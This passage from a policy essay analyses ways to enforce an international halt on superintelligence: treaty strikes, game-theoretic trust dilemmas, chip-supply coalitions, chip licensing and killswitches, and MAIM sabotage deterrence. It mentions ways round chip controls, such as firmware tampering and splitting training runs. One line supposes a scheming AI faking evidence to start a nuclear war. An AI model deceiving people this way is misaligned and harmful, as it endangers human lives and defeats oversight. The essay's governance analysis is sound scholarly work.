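The essay mainly compares cooperation on a halt to wartime alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. More recently, the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. MIRI uses these cases to explain why Washington and Beijing might accept heavy costs and work together without trusting each other. At its height, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

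The comparison also sets the proposal apart from nonproliferation, which aims to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. MIRI wants to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from creating it. NATO is a worse model than a wartime coalition because it exists to deter an attack rather than defeat an enemy, and deterrence is not enough.

MIRI admits that the threat from AI is less clear than an invading army and does not come from outside in the same way. That difference is large, because China and the Soviet Union did not have to be convinced that they were in danger after Japan invaded one and Germany invaded the other. An AI coalition would have to agree on a danger that had not yet appeared, and the first state it attacked might have attacked nobody. Wartime coalitions also tend to be short, while a halt might have to last for decades. The longest on MIRI's list is the Chinese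 one, which it dates from 1936 to 1946, but Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country.

### Unilateral action and retaliation

Under Article XII, a single member can judge the evidence, choose the target and attack before any other government has examined the case. The attacker must publicly explain the purpose of the attack but does not have to show its evidence. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterward, and because its rulings need the agreement of both the United States and China, either could block a ruling against itself. The review would therefore restrain a regional power much more than it would the two countries best able to carry out such attacks.

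If military action required approval in advance, the United States or China could use its veto to protect a friendly government or itself, and a deadlocked council would be useless against a project that needed only weeks. Scher and colleagues add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. This is true, but their draft goes further by asking every other member to accept such action. Members could at least require an attacker to share its evidence with them in confidence beforehand, which might delay an attack by only hours.

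Members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. This promise is weak because it doesn't bind non-members or former members, which are among the most likely targets. A member caught cheating would still be formally bound, but it would already have broken a more important promise and could always argue that the attack was not measured.

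The clause could still keep a target's allies out of the fight, and North Korea might fear losing China's protection more than losing a data center. But the clause would not reduce the threat from North Korea's own missiles.

The promise is hardest to believe between the United States and China. Taken literally, Article XII would let the United States bomb a Chinese data center based on its own reading of the evidence, and China would have to accept the attack if it was necessary and proportionate. China would have the same right against the United States. Neither government would likely comply.

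Mutual killswitches may be a better option for the United States and China. If they were installed in both countries' covered chip clusters, each country could permanently shut down the other's clusters without firing a missile. Scher and colleagues mention this option only as a way to discourage withdrawal, and Scher has acknowledged that controls built into current chips have major security problems when a state owns the chips and can tamper with them. A killswitch would also be useless against chips that a government had never declared.

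## The case that a halt would need little force

Advocates of force expect some governments to still want superintelligence after a halt begins. Other supporters of a halt think most governments would lose interest once they were confident that their rivals had stopped. They also think a coalition could keep the rest short of chips. Enforcement would then consist mainly of inspections and trade rules, and governments would seldom or never have to consider an air strike.

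### A trust dilemma between rivals

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the argument about confidence in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the usual case for an American race to superintelligence, which assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that well-informed states put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to keep control. Even if they kept control, a handful of officials or executives would have the means to take over their own country.

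A government that accepts all this would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a mutual halt. The table shows invented payoffs for one state in a trust dilemma.

| | The other state refrains | The other state races |
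|---|---|---|
| This state refrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 1 |

If this state thinks the other will refrain with probability *q*, refraining is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Refraining is better when 4*q* > 1 + 2*q*, that is, when *q* is above 50 percent.

A government in this position needs only to believe that its rival is more likely than not to comply. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a mutual halt is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 2, which lowers the required chance of compliance to one in nine. Inspections could therefore miss many violations and still keep both sides in the agreement. Katzke and Futerman doubted that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so their treaty would work by changing what each state expects the other to do.

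In one example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build one. Inspections that cut the 20 percent to 5 would make not building the safer choice, without any threats.

Governments often dislike inspections, because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor than most weapons, because it would be large, distinct from ordinary AI and not yet part of the economy. Their argument is less convincing for MIRI's draft, which sets its training limit so low that inspectors would have to look inside ordinary commercial data centers.

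### Governments that doubt the danger

The example's conclusion depends on racing alone being worth less than a mutual halt. A government that trusts its engineers to control superintelligence might value racing alone at 6. Racing is then worth 6*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 5*q*, which is always more than the 4*q* it expects from halting. Reassuring this government that its rival will halt only makes racing more attractive. A rival that understands this will race as well, even if it is fully convinced of the danger, because it gets 1 if both race and 0 if it halts alone.

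*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be before building alone stops being attractive. If catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50 percent if the two are equal, 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who had argued that mutual restraint makes sense only for people who put the risk well above 50 percent.

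These thresholds are minimums. With the essay's payoffs and catastrophe nine times as bad, a government that sees exactly a 10 percent risk would refrain only if it were certain that its rival would too. At a 20 percent risk, it would need to be about 44 percent confident. We also don't know how much leaders value winning. A reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence might mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which could matter to an elderly head of state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks that leaders who take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of months could become permanent.

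*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar dividing line for two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. Suppose arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the normal pace still has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, a gain of 0.2 × (10 − 2), or 1.6. If the shared harm from a riskier AGI is above 1.6, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race, and the countries need a way to verify that they are both holding back. The model assumes both governments see the same risks and rewards, but real governments may not.

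A government that is behind has a further reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. If the winner takes everything, catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, and the paper's settings for well-informed enemies apply, two equally capable states will both pause if they trust each other. But if the leader would win an even contest 88 percent of the time, the laggard will cut corners while the leader pauses, because doing so raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader will pause anyway, because it fears catastrophe more than being overtaken.

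In that model, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence later, so the laggard expects to lose if it waits. The laggard might prefer a halt that bound the leader for decades to a race, because the halt would spare it that defeat. But the laggard would have to believe the leader's promise, and the leader would be the state best able to break that promise.

Roussel and colleagues argued that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would make a halt more likely. They cited expert statements, new government safety institutes and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls of Americans are weak evidence of what the leaders who would make the decision think, particularly in China.

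Reassurance also has to cover every state that could build superintelligence. If seven other states decide independently and each is 90 percent likely to refrain, the chance that all seven will refrain is only 48 percent, just below the threshold in the first example.

The trust argument still relies on a threat of force, though one that states would seldom have to carry out. Katzke and Futerman cited Yudkowsky's air strikes as an example of enforcement that a treaty would probably not need, and suggested that the specter of conflict "may be enforcement enough." But that specter is one of their reasons for thinking a race unattractive. A government that was sure nobody would attack its project would have more reason to race alone.

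### A coalition that controls the chip supply

Even a government that cannot be reassured would need chips. In its post on states outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposed a coalition of the United States, China and the other countries that make AI chips or the equipment for them. It would include the home countries of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the South Korean and American companies that dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. The team thinks outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips without these countries. An outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, and it could not rent replacements, because coalition members would monitor all use of their large clusters.

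Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for approved uses of AI. Poorer members would get technical help, and the founders would pay for much of the early monitoring because the cost might otherwise keep small countries out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, described two more incentives. Members could pool money and talent in a joint research laboratory, and they could close their markets to AI from countries that failed to meet international standards, much as the European Union excludes AI systems that break its rules.

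Coalition members would deny outsiders AI chips and chip-making machines, and would ban imports of AI services from them. The import ban would protect companies inside the coalition from competitors that saved money by ignoring safety rules. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a holdout state to continue such work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for safer research jobs at home, making it more expensive for a holdout to hire away experts.

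*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower version. Members of its "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop selling large quantities of the best chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The agreement would build on the US export controls of October 2022, which already depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

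These rewards are worth most to countries that could not build superintelligence anyway. A country with no large data centers gains a lot from supervised computing and gives up very little, while one with its own clusters would have to let inspectors into them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear technology, and India, Pakistan and Israel still stayed out. The penalties are more likely to work against a determined government, because a shortage of chips limits what it can build even if sanctions never change its leaders' minds.

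### Licenses that lapse

A seller normally loses control of a chip on delivery. Some researchers want chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing permission. CNAS proposed a version of this in 2024, in which a chip would need a valid operating license to run, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how such licenses could enforce a halt. A regulator would grant each chip an allowance of computation, and the chip would count its operations and shut down or slow drastically when the allowance ran out. The owner would then need a new license, which could arrive on a physical device if the data center had no internet connection. The regulator would refuse to issue one if someone had moved the chip to a forbidden country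 or the owner had broken the rules, so the coalition could stop a training run without sending anyone to the site.

Al Ramiah and colleagues thought manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips within about a year by updating the chips' firmware, their built-in basic software. But a well-funded government might tamper with the firmware or forge licenses. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of separate security blocks into each new chip. The blocks would check that a license carried a genuine digital signature, and a fresh random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old license.

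*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, which would seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforced agreed rules, including limits on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues expected the design to take several years of research. They also warned that a builder might evade limits on individual chips by dividing one large training run into many small ones.

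Chipmakers are a further obstacle. Nvidia rejected remote controls of this kind in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, pointing out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its processors. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress has been considering, is much milder. It would make exporters verify where advanced chips are, but it would not let anyone turn them off.

An industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible," but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year to impose the first requirements. It also allows "periodic" inspections, and Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic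 Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these need not be surprise visits.

Even a secure license would leave the problem of who issues it. A country that bought licensed chips would give a foreign authority the power to switch off its AI services, and if that authority were American, China would have another reason to use only its own chips. Shutting down a holdout's data centers would kill nobody directly, but if its banks and hospitals relied on them, its government might consider the shutdown an attack.

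### Chips and countries beyond the coalition's reach

Cutting off supply does nothing about the chips a holdout already has. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips would still matter even if new ones soon vastly outnumbered them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total. Licensing would not solve this problem, because an owner could refuse to install new firmware on old chips.

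A fixed stock of chips also becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If the computation needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a holdout with one twenty-seventh of the chips it needs would have enough in three years. If half of them wore out in the meantime, it would wait only about eight months longer. One discovery can also save years. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold. Research bans inside the coalition would slow this progress, and a holdout with few chips could run fewer experiments. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks such a country would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage, but it concedes that doing so gets easier the longer governments wait to form a coalition.

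The coalition would have the least power over its founders, the United States and China. If the United States left, the coalition would lose Nvidia's designs and a large share of the world's AI data centers. China already has a chip industry, and MIRI's claim that no country outside the coalition could make leading chips assumes that China is a member. Short of Protective Actions, only mutual reassurance would hold either country back, and it would work only while both governments feared superintelligence enough to keep to the halt.

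A more drastic halt might need less force. Scher and colleagues thought that if states dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to build superintelligence, which would give the others time to try everything short of an attack. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. Without the chips, the coalition also couldn't offer supervised computing, its main reward for states that join.

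## The case for relying on rivals' threats of sabotage

Some strategists expect the United States and China to restrain each other even without a coalition, because neither could safely let the other reach superintelligence alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

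### Why a rival would not sit still

The argument starts from the premise that a state whose rival was close to superintelligence would have reason to attack the rival's project first, a danger Katzke and Futerman also described. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the rival would threaten other states' survival whether it kept control of its AI or lost it, so they expected those states to disable the project rather than wait. They meant this as a warning to the United States as much as to China, and predicted that an American crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project would typically end in extreme escalation.

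Assurances would not remove the fear, because nobody could hold a dominant state to them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote that an American pledge to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example.

"Superintelligence Strategy" focuses most on the danger of an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. Developers would also be more likely to lose control, because they would barely supervise the design of each new system. A recursion is therefore the paper's main example of something that should trigger sabotage.

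Sabotage also looked feasible. The hardware for a leading model costs billions of dollars and sits in data centers that are too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja considered security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and thought a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### From espionage to strikes on data centers

Under MAIM, states would begin by spying on one another's projects. If they saw a threat, they could move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, argues that escalating gradually gives the target repeated chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

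In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also listed hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics. He thought China was much less likely to take the more extreme steps.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed several measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and they would keep refining those thresholds in talks. They would put data centers in remote places, where a strike would kill few people. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.

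States would also avoid hardening their AI projects against attack, which is an unusual thing to ask of a government with a valuable asset. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, points out that the level of security would have to be precise, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let foreign governments watch the project and disrupt it.

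### Enforcement without a treaty

Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, MAIM has no shared ban or common authority, and it can begin without a signed agreement. Each state decides for itself what it will not tolerate. The states enforcing these limits are also competitors, so they gain from crippling a rival's AI industry whether or not its projects are dangerous.

MAIM also restrains AI development less than a halt would. It is mainly a response to one state pulling far ahead, and two states advancing side by side would have less reason to attack each other. Delaney described the hoped-for result as the United States and China slowly and safely raising their capabilities together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. If any superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal, this would only postpone the disaster, unless researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligence.

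Supporters of MAIM answer that the threat of sabotage would have to come before a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja doubted that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations, or that they would hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason. In the supporters' view, the threat would give rivals that reason and could lead to a verified agreement.

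### A possible step toward a halt

MIRI's researchers consider this sequence possible but are unsure that the first stage would last. Barnett and Scher called it a "Threat of Sabotage" regime and thought its stability would depend on how well states could see each other's projects, how well they could sabotage them, and how long a breakout would take. Put as a rough inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to sabotage < breakout time

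Governments could make threats of sabotage more effective. Inspections or agreed surveillance flights, like those under the Treaty on Open Skies, would speed up detection. A ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines would keep them within reach of sabotage. Dismantling data centers and chip factories would lengthen breakout time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the main naval powers scrapped warships, is a precedent. States that did all this would be monitoring one another's chips and could stop dangerous work, which is close to the halt that MIRI wants.

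But most of these measures require an agreement. The regime would become stable largely by turning into a treaty, so it cannot replace one if the two governments refuse to negotiate. Under mutual sabotage, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rated both as low under a coordinated halt. Both writers favor a halt, but their explanation is sound. Even if the United States and China stopped fearing domination by each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

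### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return, but the two work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival's AI project threatens other states |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
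| Aim of the response | To punish the attacker | To make the project fail |
| What keeps it stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay open to attack |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI lacks or might lack most of them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to make retaliation devastating. Nuclear weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all this beforehand.

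Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this list judges MAIM by the standards of a different system. Sabotaging a project before it succeeds does not require a surviving arsenal, and the victim does not need to know who did it, because the prospect of failure discourages a state whoever causes it. This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but it fits badly with the gradual escalation they also recommend. An early act of sabotage cannot warn a government that mistakes it for a hardware fault or blames the wrong country, so the attacker has to choose between staying hidden and sending a message.

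Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, thinks the difference in timing makes MAIM dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argued that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. A government with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait when a warning is unclear and still retaliate later, but under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to act.

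Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that the pressure to strike early comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right that critics sometimes blame the proposal for the race. But the proposal includes keeping data centers exposed, which makes a first strike easier.

### Judging how close a rival is

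A state that plans to stop a rival's project at the last moment must know how close the project is to success. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubted that either the United States or China could know this reliably. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than leading American models cost.

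Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, also pointed out that many laboratories do research at once, and that a breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too. Theft may calm a government that mainly fears falling behind, since it narrows the gap, but it makes matters worse for anyone who fears loss of control, because there are then two dangerous projects.

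A government might miss a real bid for superintelligence, or it might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. The second mistake could be common. Suppose, as an illustration, that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that an agency's warning signs appear in 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the ordinary projects. The agency would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

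If a government's leaders considered domination ten times as bad as the conflict a strike would cause, and trusted the strike to work, they would attack whenever they put the danger above 10 percent. They would therefore act on every alarm that had a one-in-three chance of being right, even though a cautious government would ignore it. Arnold worried that each side would understand this about the other and try to attack first.

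Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility would make any superintelligence race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but in saying it they concede that the problem exists. They also replied that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. MIRI noted that others think it could go too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Even a year helps only if someone notices when the recursion begins, which may be hard because the shift from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them is likely to be gradual.

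Inspections would help more than either argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI objected that this is circular, because the threat is to sabotage states that cross a line, and nobody can monitor that line until inspections are in place. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as data centers that pose no danger or targets outside AI, but that would be closer to blackmail than to self-defense.

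MIRI's essay recommended drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders can see those activities, though the earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that earlier lines might prove necessary and thought the inspections they favor would help enforce them. This narrows the disagreement, but the observability problem remains unsolved for MAIM in its original form.

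### Vague red lines and doubtful threats

Wildeford and Delaney argued that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence through a long series of small advances, none of them big enough to justify an attack, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a fleet of AIs designing the next generation by themselves would be a clear enough threshold, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid.

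The reply is right that a red line can be blurry, but its example of a national blackout is less helpful than it looks. Nobody could overlook a sudden blackout, but other states could miss a gradual change inside a rival's laboratories.

The example also works against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cited the same American policy, as stated in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, to argue that rivals could be too frightened to carry out sabotage. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may protect data centers too. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that a state could prove its resolve by starting small and escalating. The mild steps are believable, since governments already hack one another, but taking them does little to make the threat of a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory believable.

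The mild steps may also stop working as companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, warned that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja expected that a government would reveal hostile intentions if it hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate or allow inspections. Yet Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure for purely defensive reasons. A rival could easily mistake a government that took his advice for one preparing a bid for dominance.

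### Whether losing the project is penalty enough

The earliest detailed critique came from RAND, eight days after an initial version of the MAIM paper appeared. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised several of the objections that others later developed, including the lack of a clear threshold for attack. They described the likely result as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." According to Mazarr, they also thought the basic threat was not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

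Their most original point was that a government loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or rivals destroy it. If the two losses are about equal, the government might as well try to build superintelligence.

A short calculation shows how demanding this makes deterrence. Let *m* be the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, *K* the project's cost and *B* the value of success. Trying is worth (1 − *m*)*B* − *K*, and not trying is worth nothing. Sabotage therefore deters only if:

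*m* > 1 − *K*/*B*

If success is worth 20 times the cost, saboteurs must succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter a project. The rate must be even higher for a nearly finished project, because money already spent no longer affects the decision to continue. MIRI concluded that sabotage would probably only delay a project, partly because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, both countries regularly sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing, more slowly. To deter a determined state, MAIM would have to threaten broader punishment, with a greater risk of war. The essay allowed that cautious leaders might still hold back if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment.

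Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A builder that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, might push it toward safer ones. Other governments could also infer its intentions from its refusal to stop. These benefits answer the charge that sabotage would be pointless, but they support a weaker claim than the original paper's prediction that no power would dare to seek a monopoly.

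### The odds, and the alternative of riding it out

Delaney later estimated how likely the whole argument was to hold, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The estimate is rough, and the three probabilities affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Even so, a one-in-four chance is poor support for a policy meant to restrain every contender.

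Two of the RAND critics have since proposed ways to make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr suggested that the United States and China gather better intelligence, keep pace with each other, protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also proposed a more resilient AI industry and better defenses against an adversary's new weapons.

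Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, so that no single advance gives one country absolute power over another. If he is right, governments have less reason to sabotage each other, but if progress comes in a sudden leap, a well-protected data center would be harder to stop when stopping it mattered most. Neither RAND plan would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and Frelinger and Mueller stated that theirs was not meant to slow progress.

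## The case that needing force counts against a halt

Supporters of a halt have said openly that it may need force. Opponents treat this as a reason to reject a halt, but their objections differ. Some fear that a strike would start a nuclear war. Some think no nuclear power would believe a threat to strike. Others worry about what governments would do with the power to bomb over AI, or think that talk of war puts people off milder measures. Answering one objection can strengthen another. For example, a more credible threat is less likely to end in war, but it gives more power to whoever makes it.

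### The risk of nuclear war

*Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (titotal, 2023), a blog post published the day after Yudkowsky's TIME article, argued that threatening to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries would greatly raise the risk of nuclear war without reducing the risk from AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or ruin its future.) The post granted that the proposal might make sense for Yudkowsky, who thought catastrophe nearly certain, but most of its readers put the danger much lower. It also suggested that a scheming AI might want a nuclear war and could try to start one by faking evidence of hidden chips in Russia. Humans could also fake such evidence to start a war.

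Some people who favor slowing AI share the fear of war. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was writing for himself, supports building the means to restrain AI development. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he warned that the more a coalition relies on coercion, the greater the risk of a war between great powers, which could endanger humanity's whole future, especially if it involved new AI-powered weapons. He still thought a threat of attack might be needed as a backstop in case a member threw out the inspectors and began to rebuild.

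titotal argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options. Governments could spend billions or even trillions on safety research, and they could cut off a holdout's trade, chips and internet access. This is a good reason to try those measures first, as MIRI's draft treaty generally requires. It doesn't tell a coalition what to do if they fail.

### Weighing a strike against the project

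Let *p* be the chance that a project left alone causes a catastrophe, *q* the chance that a strike prevents it, and *e* the chance that the strike starts a major war. A strike is then the better choice when:

*p* × *q* × (loss from AI catastrophe) > *e* × (loss from war)

Suppose that *p* is 10 percent, *q* is 30 percent and *e* is 5 percent, and count the loss from the war as 100. If an AI catastrophe would be equally bad, the strike removes an expected loss of 3 and adds one of 5, so it does more harm than good. If an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the strike removes an expected loss of 30 and still adds one of 5.

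A strike makes sense only if an AI catastrophe would be more than *e* / (*p* × *q*) times as bad as the war.

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Chance a strike prevents it (*q*) | Chance of war (*e*) | How many times worse than the war the catastrophe must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 5% | 17 |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 1.7 |
| 40% | 30% | 5% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 10 |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 10 |
| 1% | 5% | 30% | 600 |

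The first three rows span the range of perhaps 1 to 40 percent that the philosopher William MacAskill gave for the risk of an AI takeover in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His own estimate was toward the lower end. His figures are for AI in general, not for one holdout's project, but they show how much room there is for disagreement. A strike makes sense at 1 percent only if the war would be less than a seventeenth as bad as the catastrophe, while at 40 percent it makes sense even if the war would be twice as bad.

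Two people can therefore agree that a halt might need air strikes and still disagree about whether to begin the halt. Past attacks on nuclear programs offer some evidence about *q*, and past crises between nuclear powers offer some about *e*, but there is no comparable record for *p*.

### How much worse extinction is than war

About 8 billion people are alive today. Counting only them, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be ten times as bad as a war that killed 800 million and twice as bad as one that killed 4 billion. With the second war, the example comes out at 6 against 5, nearly a tie.

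Counting future generations changes this, because extinction would prevent all of them from being born, while the survivors of a war could rebuild. Carlsmith thinks ignoring them would be a glaring moral omission. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once concluded, within a utilitarian framework, that reducing existential risk by one percentage point might justify delaying technology for more than 10 million years.

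Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, objected to relying on this conclusion. (He is not the Barnett who wrote MIRI's research agenda.) He thought it rested on four doubtful assumptions: that a civilization twice as large is twice as good, that replacing everyone now alive with other people would involve no moral loss, that a long delay would not make the eventual civilization worse, and that distant benefits count as much as present ones. He considered the third especially weak because, if human values are so fragile that they might be lost through AI, they might also be lost through a million years of cultural change.

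Giving great weight to the future also makes a war over enforcement look worse. If nearly all the value lies in future generations, the main harm of such a war is the chance that it ends in extinction or a permanent collapse. If that chance is 10 percent, an AI catastrophe is only ten times as bad as the war, however many people might live in the future. If it is 1 percent, the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad. Anyone who opposes strikes because nuclear war could end humanity therefore needs to estimate how likely that is.

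### Strikes that only delay

The formula assumes that a strike either prevents the catastrophe or fails, but a holdout can often rebuild. The value of a strike then depends on what people do while the holdout rebuilds.

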